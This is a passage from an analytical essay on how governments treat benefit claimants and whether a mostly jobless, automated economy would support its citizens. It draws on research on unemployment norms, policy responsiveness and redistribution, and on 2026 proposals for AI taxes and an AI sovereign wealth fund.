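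The example depends on the numbers I chose, and nobody knows whether a real country has a tipping point or where it would be. During the pandemic, the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with jobs fell from about 80% to 70%, then returned to about 80% within roughly two years. The work norm survived, as we would expect if the tipping point was below 70%, or if the norm hardly depends on how many people work.

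### Unemployment hurts less where it is common

The economist Andrew Clark found better evidence that other people's joblessness matters. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), he used seven years of a British survey that asked the same people about their mental wellbeing every year. Unemployed people generally had lower wellbeing than those with jobs. But the gap was smaller if their partner or other adults in their home were also unemployed, or if unemployment was high among people of the same sex in their region. The pattern was much stronger for men, and it remained after Clark allowed for lasting differences between individuals.

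The result is surprising because high local unemployment makes it harder to find another job, which should make unemployed people more miserable. Chan and colleagues interpret it to mean that people judge themselves by the standards of those around them. Clark also found that people whose wellbeing fell most when they lost their jobs were less likely to remain unemployed. Shame may therefore push people back to work, as in the Swedish model, and high unemployment could last longer because being unemployed feels less shameful.

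A German study that Chan and colleagues cite also found that unemployed people became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their incomes and daily routines hardly changed. A wider European study found 23% less depression once people were old enough to retire early. They were still without work, but nobody expected them to look for it any more. An analysis of 29 studies found that unemployment harms wellbeing more in countries with a stronger work norm.

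Widespread unemployment does harm too. People who still have jobs can become less happy when those around them lose theirs, perhaps because they worry about being next. Chan and colleagues also mention research in which job loss raised mortality more in places with high unemployment. Feeling less ashamed evidently doesn't make up for the other problems in places where few people can find work.

Clark measured how unemployed people felt, not how much their neighbours would pay to support them. An unemployed man may feel less ashamed when many others in his town are also out of work, while voters in richer towns think as badly of him as ever. No region in Clark's survey came close to having most adults out of work, so applying his result to a mostly jobless society goes far beyond his data.

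### What could keep blame alive

If most people did not work, most of them would probably feel less ashamed of it and be less inclined to blame others in the same position. They could also vote for generous benefits out of self-interest. But blame could still survive, for several reasons.

The work norm could persist mainly because some people would still have jobs. Chan and colleagues expect it to persist if automation is uneven, and to go on hurting those who lose out. Clark's results suggest this is because people compare themselves with a partner, a household or a region, and hardly anybody compares themselves with the national average. If automation eliminated office jobs in one city but left hospital and construction jobs in another, people in the second city could go on thinking of work as normal.

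Even a few vacancies would make it possible to blame individuals for a general shortage. If 1,000 people want 200 jobs, 800 will go without however hard they try. Yet an official can tell any one of the 800 that they might have got a job if they had sent more applications. This can be true of each person individually, but not of all 800 at once. Voters who know someone who found a job may also conclude that those without work could have found it by trying harder.

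Benefit rules can also lead people to keep blaming claimants. Handler (2002) described how American and European governments had turned benefits from a right of citizenship into something like a contract, under which claimants must meet obligations to be paid. Officials then have to decide who has tried hard enough and whose excuse is good enough. Handler thought that busy officials would stereotype claimants, favour those who seemed likely to respond and penalise the difficult ones. Some people would always fail the tests, so a policy meant to bring them back into society would exclude them. If there were fewer jobs and the tests stayed in place, more people would fail, and official records would show more claimants breaking the rules.

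Politicians would still have reasons to look for a Lazy Robert. In a country with tens of millions of people on benefits, they could always find one who was rude, spent the money badly or boasted of doing nothing. Voters who were on benefits themselves might also be swayed, since they could believe that they had lost their careers to machines while other claimants had never wanted a career.

The pandemic suggests that this division is likely. A government might give a generous payment to workers who could show that AI had replaced them, and leave existing claimants on the old benefits with the old conditions. At first the two groups would be easy to tell apart, because the displaced workers would have recent payslips and a known employer. After about twenty years, many people without work would never have had a job to lose. They would be no more to blame than the displaced workers, but they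 would have neither the job loss that made voters sympathetic nor a record of contributions. They would get the generous payment only if the law had given it to everyone instead of tying it to a lost job.

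## What explains good and bad treatment across the cases

Four explanations for how states treat claimants are public blame, the state's need for their work, their political power and the money available. The table compares the nine cases on all four, with political power split into votes, numbers, organisation and help from the courts. The entries are rough judgments. The Gulf has two rows because its governments treat citizens and migrants so differently, and Bihar represents the payments in India and Mexico. "Money per person" means what the government could have afforded, regardless of what it spent.

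| Case | Need for their work | Vote | Numbers | Organisation | Help from courts | Seen as deserving | Money per person | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paupers around 1834 | high at harvest, low in winter | no | large | riots | little | less and less | low | income support, then the workhouse |
| American mothers on AFDC, 1960–75 | low | yes | 3 million families by 1973 | strong for a few years | strong | mostly no | high | easier access, fairer procedure |
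| Americans on cash and food aid since 1996 | low for some, real for many | yes | 1 million families on cash aid, 42 million people on food aid | weak | some | cash aid no, food aid mixed | high | cuts and more conditions |
| Australians with Robodebt notices | many had jobs | yes | 433,000 | online campaign | decisive but late | no | high | unlawful debts, later repaid |
| British and American pensioners | very low | yes, high turnout | one Briton in six | strong | hardly needed | yes | high | secure pensions |
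| Gulf citizens | low | little or none | under half of residents | restricted | weak | yes, by descent | high | generous, but Kuwait can end it |
| Gulf migrants | high | no | about 30 million | restricted | weak | no | high | low pay, few rights |
| Alaskans | low for the state budget, high for employers | yes | nearly everyone | weak | sued and lost | yes | high | equal payment, cut by three-quarters |
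| Poor women in Bihar | low | yes | 15 million | weak | little | unclear | low | cash before an election |
| Pandemic claimants, 2020–21 | low while workplaces were shut | yes | tens of millions | weak | little | yes | high | generous, then withdrawn |

### Need for their work

In these cases, how well a state treats people does not depend on how much it needs their work. Gulf states need migrants' work but treat them badly, while states treat pensioners well without needing their work. American mothers on cash aid and Australians with Robodebt notices won better treatment although nobody needed their work more than before.

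The state-dependence argument still holds in its narrower form, which is that people gain leverage when a state needs them and cannot easily replace or coerce them. This fits the scientists and investors whom Gulf rulers court, and Kuwaitis after the Iraqi invasion.

But demand for labour can also make a government harsher, as it did for American mothers at harvest time and for pandemic claimants in 2021. The argument includes demand for labour only as a reason for governments to be kind, so it would be incomplete even if its other steps were right.

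### Votes, numbers, organisation and courts

Political power explains claimants' treatment better, but none of its four parts is enough alone. Mothers on cash aid could vote, but Congress still abolished their programme in 1996, while most Gulf citizens have done well without a meaningful vote. Food aid is the clearest evidence that large numbers are not enough, since its millions of claimants could not stop Congress from cutting it. Organisation helped American mothers for a few years, but their movement collapsed long before 1996, and pandemic claimants got generous payments without organising.

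Courts stopped Robodebt and gave American claimants a right to a hearing, but Alaskans lost their case. American judges have also disagreed about how much privacy claimants have. California's supreme court held early-morning searches of claimants' homes unconstitutional in 1967. In 2006 a federal appeals court upheld a San Diego County programme in which law-enforcement officers arrived unannounced at applicants' homes and looked through closets and garbage. Officials generally denied benefits to applicants who refused to let them in, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality. The dissenting judges pointed out that the government does not search the medicine cabinets of farmers who receive subsidies.

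Together, the four parts of the explanation fit most of the cases in the table. Gulf citizens are an exception, unless political power includes a ruler's fear of revolt. Counting that fear may well be right, but it makes the explanation very hard to refute. Almost any group that does well has a vote, a lawyer, a large membership or the capacity to riot, and it is easy to decide afterwards which of these mattered.

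### Reputation and money

Deservingness explains why pensioners and pandemic claimants did well and why cash aid shrank. It does not explain why American mothers made their biggest gains when many voters and officials disapproved of them. It also does not explain why Alaska cut its dividend by three-quarters, since nobody accused the whole population of laziness. Gulf migrants do most of the work, so they should score well on control and reciprocity, two of van Oorschot's five criteria. Of the five, only identity predicts how badly Gulf governments treat them, and his list does not establish in advance which criterion will matter most.

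Government finances explain why Oman and Bahrain can no longer promise every young citizen a state job. They don't explain Kuwait, where a rich government took citizenship from some people and left most others' benefits alone. They also don't explain American cash aid, where states left billions unspent, or Bihar, a poor state that still found money for women before an election.

A combination of factors fits the table somewhat better. Money, reputation and an approaching election affect how much a government offers, while laws and courts affect how easily it can withdraw benefits. Pandemic payments were generous but had an expiry date. Social Security is also generous, and its payments continue without a yearly vote. Kuwaitis had generous benefits that the emir could end by decree. This explanation fits these cases reasonably well, but nobody has tested it on others. Legal protection also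 did not stop Congress from repealing the right to cash aid.

### Whose opinions policy follows

Political scientists have tried to measure poor voters' influence by comparing opinion polls with what governments later do. The best-known study is Gilens's *Affluence and Influence* (2012). He took 1,779 policy changes that American pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and estimated support for each among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He then checked whether each change happened within four years.

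Across all the proposals, support from any of the three groups made a change more likely. But rich and poor often agree, so Gilens looked separately at the 723 proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. He estimated that when support among the richer group rose from 20% to 80%, the chance of adoption rose from about 20% to 47%. The same rise among the poorer group increased the chance from 34% to 35%. He concluded that the government's responsiveness is "strongly tilted toward the most affluent citizens".

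One possible explanation was the American system of private campaign donations. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer (2018), in *Government of the People, by the Elite, for the Rich*, tested this by repeating the analysis in Germany, where parties get most of their money from the state and their members. They collected 842 proposals from 1980 to 2013. Polls recorded income for only 222 of these, so they also compared occupations, using 746 proposals.

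| German group | Chance of adoption if 10% of the group are in favour | If 90% are in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 10th income percentile | 69% | 57% |
| 50th income percentile | 62% | 63% |
| 90th income percentile | 46% | 74% |
| Unskilled workers | 59% | 62% |
| Self-employed | 43% | 73% |

The fall for the poorest group is not statistically significant. On the 134 proposals where rich and poor differed by at least 10 points, it is significant and much steeper, with the chance of adoption dropping from 81% to 42% as support among the poor rises. Elsässer and colleagues conclude that campaign money cannot be the main cause of the bias. Other possible causes are lobbying, low turnout among the poor and the background of legislators. In 2013, 85% of legislators had a university degree, compared with 15% of the population.

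The most serious criticism of this research comes from Enns (2026), who argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that looking only at disputed proposals produced Gilens's result. The problem is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each of two groups disappears in the combined data.

Suppose there are four kinds of proposal. The rich like the first two more than the poor do. Among the poor, 20% support the first and 40% the second, and these become law 40% and 50% of the time. The rich like the other two less than the poor do. Among the poor, 60% support the third and 80% the fourth, and these become law 35% and 45% of the time. Within each pair, 20 more points of support from the poor raises the chance of success by 10 points. But a line fitted through all four is flat, as if the opinions of the poor made no difference.

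To see whether this could happen with realistic data, Enns simulated 1,000 sets of proposals in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence. On a scale where zero means no influence, Gilens's method gave the poor a score of −0.01 and the rich 0.49, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 from the real data. When Enns controlled for which group liked each real proposal more, the two groups' scores were about equal, at 0.33 and 0.31.

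Even after this correction, proposals had a better chance of passing if the rich liked them more than the poor did. In Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this was so different from the usual view that the rich have more influence. Enns replied that it may not be an advantage at all. Only 17% of the richer group supported a 1986 proposal to cut Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, so a better chance of its passing would have pleased few of them. This is a fair point about Medicare, but it is less persuasive when most rich people want something that most poor people oppose.

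When rich and middle-income people want opposite things, the two groups seem to win about equally often. Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, mention an analysis of Gilens's data in which the two groups disagreed on only about one proposal in ten, and the rich won 53% of the time. "Rich" here means the 90th percentile of income, which Enns puts at about $155,000 a year for a family in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers earn in Bakersfield, California. These data therefore don't directly measure the influence of billionaires.

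Enns's objection applies most clearly to the German figures for disputed proposals. It applies less to the figures for all 222 proposals, though the opinions of rich and poor Germans are also highly correlated. Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that policy follows the rich more closely overall. The size of the gap varied widely with the statistical method, and it was smaller in the United States than in other rich democracies.

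So poor voters probably have some influence, but less than richer ones. *Representational Inequality and Welfare State Change*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, argues that this inequality helps explain how governments have restructured welfare. But low income cannot fully explain bad treatment. Older Americans in Campbell's data also had low incomes, and Social Security was still among the safest benefits.

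### The paradox of redistribution

Social Security may be safe partly because it pays rich and poor alike. In 1998 the Swedish scholars Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued more generally that the more a country aims its benefits at the poor, the less it reduces poverty and inequality. They called this the paradox of redistribution. The Economic History Society's *The Paradox of Redistribution in time* explains the reasoning. A means-tested benefit may redistribute more for every euro spent, but it sets the poor against a middle class that pays for it and gets nothing. A universal benefit gives both groups a reason to support a larger budget.

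Suppose 20 of a country's 100 households are poor, and a means-tested benefit with a budget of £1,000 a week gives each of them £50. If the government instead pays every household the same amount, the poor are better off only if the budget exceeds £5,000 a week, leaving aside the taxes they pay. In this example, then, Korpi and Palme's theory holds only if the middle class accepts a budget more than five times as large. If it accepts a budget only three times as large, each poor household gets £30, which is £20 less than under the means test.

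Their evidence came from 11 rich democracies, mostly in the mid-1980s, and they did not test whether middle-class voters behave this way. Later surveys cast doubt on that assumption, because they found fairly similar class divisions in countries with different kinds of benefits. The American sociologist Lane Kenworthy found that the link between universal benefits and redistribution was strong in 1985 but had disappeared by 2005. *Benefits targeting ‘weakly linked’ to redistribution*, a summary by the research project Poverty and Social Exclusion, describes a re-test that found only a very weak relationship between targeting and redistribution across countries. If anything, countries that targeted more redistributed more, especially when they also spent a lot.

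Jacques and Noël think these tests measured the wrong thing. The usual measure of targeting is the share of the money that reaches the poor, but this also depends on who is poor. If families with children are poorer than average, a child benefit for every family will look targeted. They instead used the share of benefits that are means-tested and the share of social spending that is private, and found that the paradox still held across 20 countries between 2000 and 2011. The dispute therefore depends partly on what counts as a universal system. Comparisons between countries also cannot easily rule out that strong solidarity produces both universal benefits and low inequality.

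The nine cases are also mixed on whether broad programmes are better protected than means-tested ones. British MPs protected a disability payment that people can get at any income and let the government cut a means-tested one. But Alaska's legislators cut the state's dividend even though it goes to nearly everyone. The political scientist Paul Pierson found that in the 1980s Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut means-tested programmes less than some broader ones. Broad programmes cost more, so a government can save more by cutting them.

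### How benefit systems affect political participation

Benefit rules can also affect whether claimants defend themselves. For *Unwanted Claims* (2000), the American political scientist Joe Soss interviewed mothers on AFDC and people on Social Security Disability Insurance, which covers people who worked before they became disabled. He described how AFDC claimants learned from their caseworkers that complaining was useless or risky, and came to expect the same from government in general. Disability claimants, who dealt with a more predictable office, did not draw this lesson. Mothers whose children attended Head Start, a preschool programme that invites parents to help run it, were also more confident about taking part in politics.

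Disability claimants differ from young single mothers in many ways besides the office they deal with, such as age and work history, so the contrast does not prove that the office made disability claimants more confident. The Head Start comparison is better because all the mothers in it were on the same benefit, though more confident mothers may have been more likely to enrol their children.

Larger studies have similar findings. Bussi and Dupuy, in an article for Social Europe, summarise research by Bruch and colleagues on three means-tested American programmes, where caseworkers' intrusiveness and paternalism had a statistically significant effect on claimants' civic and political participation. Bussi and Dupuy also describe a British study by Watson, who found that people whose benefits came with conditions took less part in civic life and were less confident that ordinary people could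 influence the government. Conditions seemed to discourage people on means-tested benefits, but had less effect, and sometimes a positive one, on people who had earned their benefit through contributions. This suggests that claimants can accept obligations without feeling powerless if they also believe they have a right to the money.

Most of this evidence shows that harsh treatment and low participation occur together, and each could contribute to the other. Elsässer and colleagues likewise note that low turnout among poor Germans could be a cause or a result of politicians ignoring them. Harsh treatment does not always silence people. AFDC led to the National Welfare Rights Organization, and Robodebt led to an online campaign within months. In both cases, claimants found others with the same grievance, and activists or lawyers who could help them.

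If harsh welfare systems do discourage political participation, then claimants' political power partly depends on how they are treated, as well as influencing it. Parliament made the link explicit in 1832, when it took the vote from paupers in the boroughs. A modern benefit office can have a similar but milder effect without any change to electoral law.

### Seven possible causes and nine cases

The table lists seven possible causes. Even if each were simply present or absent, they could combine in 128 ways, and ten rows can cover at most ten of those. One good counterexample can refute the claim that a cause always decides the outcome, but it can't show that the cause has no effect. For example, pensioners do well without being needed, but they might do even better if they were.

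The causes also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which matters most. The United States, Britain and Australia are all rich, hold elections and have independent courts, while Gulf rulers restrict votes, courts and organisations. Good treatment may itself improve a group's reputation, which makes the "deserving" column harder to interpret. People might think less of pensioners if pensions came with fraud investigators and compulsory job searches.

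Selection may bias the comparison against the state-dependence argument. These nine groups are well documented because governments paid them, investigated them or fought them in court. The argument predicts neglect, and a state that stops building clinics leaves fewer court rulings and official reports. Poverty like Equatorial Guinea's may be more typical than generosity like Kuwait's among people whose rulers do not need them.

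Changes within one country are better evidence than differences between countries, because more of the background stays the same. The best test of this kind comes from the American counties that got legal aid offices, and it suggests that lawyers help claimants even when demand for the claimants' work hasn't risen. But employers in those counties still needed most adults to work, and the table includes no democracy in which most voters had lost their economic leverage.

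## Where the comparison with an automated state holds and fails

Today's claimants live in economies that run on other people's work, so their history can't show directly what would happen if most voters lost their economic leverage. Two models from political economy help by predicting how a jobless majority would vote and when a government would give that majority what it wants.

### What a jobless majority would vote for

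*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981), by the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard, models a state that taxes all income at one rate and pays everyone an equal share of the revenue. People with below-average incomes gain because they get back more than they pay in. But taxes also discourage work and shrink the economy, so even people who gain don't usually want the highest possible rate. Under majority rule, the tax rate is the one preferred by the median voter, who is richer than half the electorate and poorer than the other half. A few very high incomes usually pull the average income above the median, so this voter wants some redistribution, and the tax rate rises as the gap between the average and the median widens.

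A textbook simplification makes this easy to calculate. Let *y* be the median voter's income, *ȳ* the average income and *t* the tax rate, and suppose that taxation wastes a share *t*²/2 of all income. Everyone then receives (*t* − *t*²/2)*ȳ*, and the median voter ends up with

(1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *t*²/2)*ȳ*.

This is largest when *t* = 1 − *y*/*ȳ*. The table applies the formula to invented figures.

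| | Before automation | Jobs lost, output unchanged | Jobs lost, output doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | £50,000 | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Median voter's income before tax | £40,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Tax rate the median voter prefers | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Payment to each person | £9,000 | £24,000 | £49,500 |
| Median voter's final income | £41,000 | £26,000 | £50,500 |

If machines take most of the median voter's earnings and output stays the same, the voter chooses an 80% tax but still ends up £15,000 worse off. Such a high rate wastes almost a third of all income. If output doubles instead, the voter ends up richer than before. On these assumptions, the economy has to grow by just over 60% before redistribution makes up for the lost wages. Less growth would be enough if machines' profits were easier to tax than wages.

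The model therefore predicts that mass job loss would lead to much more redistribution as long as votes count, but its record is mixed. Governments tend to redistribute least where inequality is greatest, which the economic historian Peter Lindert called the "Robin Hood paradox". Alaskans on modest incomes could have elected legislators who would tax high incomes and pay the full dividend, but they haven't. The model also leaves out disapproval of people who don't work, and the many voters who would rather have a job than a payment. Its figures are better read as roughly what a jobless majority could win than as a forecast of what it would get.

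### When repression costs less than concession

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson propose a theory of why rulers share power. A ruler facing a possible revolt can repress it or make concessions, and concedes when repression would leave the ruler worse off. A promise of money may not be enough, because people know the ruler can stop paying once the danger has passed. The ruler may then have to give them the vote, which lets them keep claiming a share. Aidt and Franck tested this theory in their study of the Swing riots, though their results are disputed.

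Suppose that people will stay quiet for £30 billion a year. To repress them instead, the ruler would need £25 billion for soldiers and police, and strikes would cost him another £20 billion in lost output. Suppose also that machines could do the policing for £5 billion, and that strikes would cost only £2 billion if machines did most other work too. Repression would then cost:

| | Human soldiers and police | Automated policing |
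|---|---|---|
| Economy that needs workers | £45 billion | £25 billion |
| Automated economy | £27 billion | £7 billion |

In this example, the ruler pays the £30 billion only if he needs both workers and human police. Automated policing makes repression cheaper than paying. An automated economy does too, because strikes no longer cost him much, so citizens could lose their bargaining power even if the police and soldiers were still human.

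The £30 billion isn't fixed either, because people will settle for roughly what they could expect to gain from a revolt. If a revolt were hopeless, they might settle for very little. The ruler could then pay them that and never need to use force, so peace would not be evidence that citizens had any power.

Democratic governments make a similar calculation when they consider ignoring voters or restricting their rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that a state will lose less by rolling back civil liberties as ordinary people contribute less to it. This is plausible, but both the theory and the example assume that rulers consider only what they stand to lose. The Gulf monarchies give some reason to doubt that, because they also spend heavily in years without unrest.

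### A richer country with a jobless majority

A jobless majority would have an advantage over today's claimants, whom workers can easily outvote. Workers could not outvote a majority of the electorate, although politicians could still divide it.

An automated economy would probably also produce more per person, so generosity would take a smaller share of a ruler's income. In the fully automated version of the example, paying people costs £23 billion a year more than repressing them. That is 23% of the income of a ruler with £100 billion a year, but only about 1% for a ruler with £2 trillion, who might pay it out of a mild dislike of violence. But people would also have more to gain from revolting against the richer ruler, and might demand more.

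Greater output would not automatically make people better off. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities less affordable even as the economy grew. Even a payment that rose with average prices could fall behind the cost of necessities if rent and electricity rose faster than other prices.

Harsh rules meant to push people into work would also lose their economic purpose. One objection to a large basic income, made in an article from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford University, is that millions of people would never work and everyone else would go without the goods and services they would have produced. If machines could produce those things, the objection would mostly disappear.

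Other objections to paying people who don't work would remain. City Journal warns that an AI-funded income would support people who already do not work, a group it associates with drug use, crime and unmarried parenthood. People could still make that objection if no one needed this group's labour. Victorian guardians wanted paupers to work partly because farmers needed them, but a future government could keep the job-search rules simply because voters thought them right.

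### The people who would no longer have to help

Claimants have often relied on allies with more economic leverage. Most workers expect to draw a pension one day, so they defend pensions. New York's caseworkers went on strike partly for better treatment of claimants. If few people worked, claimants would lose most of these allies. The state would still depend on the owners of the machines for revenue, and they could threaten to move their business or invest less. But far fewer people would have economic leverage than do now.

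Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot now do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers and police come from, because those forces may overthrow it or let others do so. Replacing them with machines would remove this limit, as well as the risk that they refuse an order.

Losing human officials would probably matter less, judging by how they have treated claimants. Benny Parrish refused to search Californian claimants' homes, but other caseworkers carried out the searches, and Australian officials mostly went along with income averaging. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if successfully controlled, would not take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction. For a claimant, an administrator that could not be prejudiced or bribed might be better than some caseworkers, as long as the rules were fair and somebody could overrule it.

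### What happens when everyone depends on a payment

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing the profits from AI and sharing them out, the obvious remedy for mass job loss, could make the political problem worse. People living on state payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes, so they would lose economic leverage over the state while it gained leverage over them.

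A worker who earns £30,000 and gets £3,000 in benefits would lose 9% of her income if the government stopped the benefits. Someone who lives entirely on a state payment would lose everything, and would have good reason to avoid annoying an official who could stop it. In Kuwait, people can lose even their citizenship, and their benefits with it.

But American pensioners also depend heavily on the state, and dependence has made them more active in politics. Officials cannot punish a pensioner for protesting by stopping the pension. A government's hold over people therefore seems to depend less on how much it pays them than on whether it can single them out. An equal payment to everyone, with a hearing before anyone could lose it, would give officials little to threaten individuals with. The government could still cut everyone's payment, but that would anger everyone at once. That anger would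 protect people less if the government no longer had to worry about elections or revolt.

### "We already know how"

In reply to these worries, Matt Bruenig, an American writer on welfare policy, argues in *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026) that governments don't need new ideas to deal with AI's effects on income. Americans already move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. He argues that generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, and free education and health care can support people out of work, while taxes and public ownership can limit how much the richest accumulate. A technology that saves labour should make these policies easier to afford.

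*The Argument* republished the essay in September 2026 as *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*. In an added introduction, the magazine's editor John Thomason credits Bruenig with the point that most Americans do not have a job at any given time. Children, pensioners and full-time carers make up much of this majority, and most of them are not destitute.

Bruenig is right that the methods exist, as the pandemic payments showed. But the majority without jobs now lives partly on the wages of the minority with jobs. Many children live with a parent who works, and workers pay most of the cost of pensions. The existing arrangement is good evidence that a country can support a jobless majority while it has over 100 million workers, but weaker evidence that it would do so without them.

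Unemployment benefits are also designed for people who will soon find another job. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job losses would require other policies. Bruenig's list includes several of these, so Bruenig and Monroe may not disagree much. Thomason admits that whether the country will adopt these policies is "another matter entirely", and the state-dependence argument is about whether it will.

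*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, makes a more careful version of the optimistic case. Trammell and Ho note that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not value highly, and that this need not stop. If one rich man cheats on his taxes today, other taxpayers fund the courts that make him pay. Owners of robots might keep enforcing taxes on one another in the same way. But they understand why people would want a firmer guarantee, because an arrangement among the wealthy could break down after a shock or a renegotiation.

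### Growth that does not fill the treasury

Bruenig expects productive technology to make welfare easier to afford, but whether it does also depends on how governments tax that technology. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, November 2026) models this for the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education.

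Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and are taxed at 40%, while profits make up the other 40% and are taxed at 20%. The government collects 32% of national income. If automation reduces wages to 55% of income, it collects 31%. If the economy has also grown by 12%, revenue still rises by about 8.5%, but that won't be enough if people want public services to grow as fast as the economy.

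In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%. The EU's combined deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of output if public services grow with demand, but falls by 1.5 points if governments hold services at their old level. Services can grow by 7.3% without adding to the pressure on budgets, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

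Claimants could end up covering the shortfall. By default, cash benefits in the model grow as fast as the economy. If governments raised them only in line with prices or wages, benefits would shrink as a share of output by more than enough to cover it. This could happen without any benefit falling in real terms or any government voting for a cut.

These effects are modest because Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone who loses work to a machine finds other work. The results would be worse if governments had to support more people without jobs. They also get worse when foreigners own the machines, because some of the profit then escapes national taxes. A fully automated state would have to tax capital much more heavily than European governments do now, or it could be short of money even in a rich economy.

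### Taxes on AI

American politicians and business leaders proposed several such taxes in 2026, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists many of them. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token, the small unit of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for their models' work. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a token tax to pay for a workforce fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing the energy that data centres use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models.

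Taxing tokens is difficult. Companies decide how their own models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing any less work. Prices per token have also fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge could start out trivial and soon exceed the price. *Position*, the 2026 paper in favour of token taxes, avoids the price problem by taxing a percentage of the bill. But it would exempt AI services that one business sells to another. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore seem to escape the tax, although the tax is meant to pay for this kind of job loss.

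None of these taxes would by itself give citizens an enforceable claim. The money would go to the government, and people would get some of it only if another law provided for it. A proposal by Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, comes a little closer. He would add 10% to token charges and keep the proceeds in a "lockbox" for displaced workers. Whether a displaced worker could sue for the money would depend on how Congress wrote the law, and a later Congress could decide to spend the money on something else.

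In The American Prospect, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed an AI tax that would both slow job losses and fund a large employment programme like those of the 1930s. These aims partly conflict, because a tax that persuades companies to keep their staff raises less money.

Jobs have political advantages over payments. According to Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, aides told President Franklin Roosevelt that cheques for the unemployed could cost much less than work programmes, but he chose the programmes, partly because he thought taxpayers would support people who were doing their share. Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama on the economy, wants full employment for the same reason, with many new jobs in care. He fears that a large equal payment to everyone would use up the money for creating those jobs.

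Whether public jobs would restore any economic leverage depends on how much people need the work. If a million care workers went on strike, patients and their families would notice within a day. Clerks with nothing much to do would put little pressure on the government by striking, and many of the Gulf's public jobs are more like theirs.

Countries that import AI have the further problem of taxing profits that go to foreign owners. Wossnig's model separates the licence fees paid to those owners from the ordinary return on machines. In the model, taxes on companies, robots or tokens mostly miss the fees, and only a levy on the money where companies earn it, or as it leaves the country, reaches them. He assumes that the fees come to about an eighth of output. Bruenig would probably dispute that figure, because he expects competition from free models to prevent large markups. If Wossnig is right,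 though, a British claimant could have a secure legal right to a payment from a government that had no access to the profits.

### Shares in the companies

Public ownership would give the state part of the companies themselves. On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of each company. Sanders's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says paying out 5% of the fund's value each year could give every American more than $1,000.

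The press release says the bill would guarantee that AI's economic benefits improve everyone's life, but the bill's section on payments is much weaker. It says the 5% is "authorized to be appropriated", which in American budget law means Congress may vote to spend the money later. Congress would also decide how to divide it between direct payments and uses such as health care and housing. Someone who received nothing would have no obvious grounds to sue. The bill cites Alaska's fund as a precedent, and that fund's dividend has the same weakness because it depends on a yearly vote.

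A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint company directors. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to approve them. Supporters of a tax paid in shares argue that public ownership would raise a lot of money. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* also defends the tax's legality, pointing out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

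Ownership might also change how the government treats AI companies. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who doubts that the state can be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. According to *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), some AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares they give up. Voters could face a similar conflict. If their dividend rose with AI profits, they would have a reason to oppose rules that protected the remaining jobs.

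Governments could instead give shares directly to individuals. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines. A basic income ranks near the bottom because citizens control the machines only through elections. A public fund also gives the state a shareholder's powers, and personal shares give people their own dividends and votes. The table compares what a citizen could enforce under these and other proposals.

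| Proposal | Where the money goes first | What a citizen could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on tokens or AI revenue | the government | nothing, unless another law creates a benefit |
| Public jobs programme | agencies that hire people | wages for work already done |
| Sanders's fund | a public fund, until Congress votes to spend it | no particular payment |
| Basic income as a legal entitlement | every resident | the full payment, until lawmakers change the law |
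| Personal shares | every resident | ownership, plus any dividend the company declares |

Personal shares offer the strongest legal claim, because courts protect private property better than they protect benefits. But people could sell their shares unless the law stopped them, and a company could keep its profits instead of paying dividends. A one-time grant of shares would also leave out everyone born afterwards, and governments have tended to treat future claimants worse than current ones.

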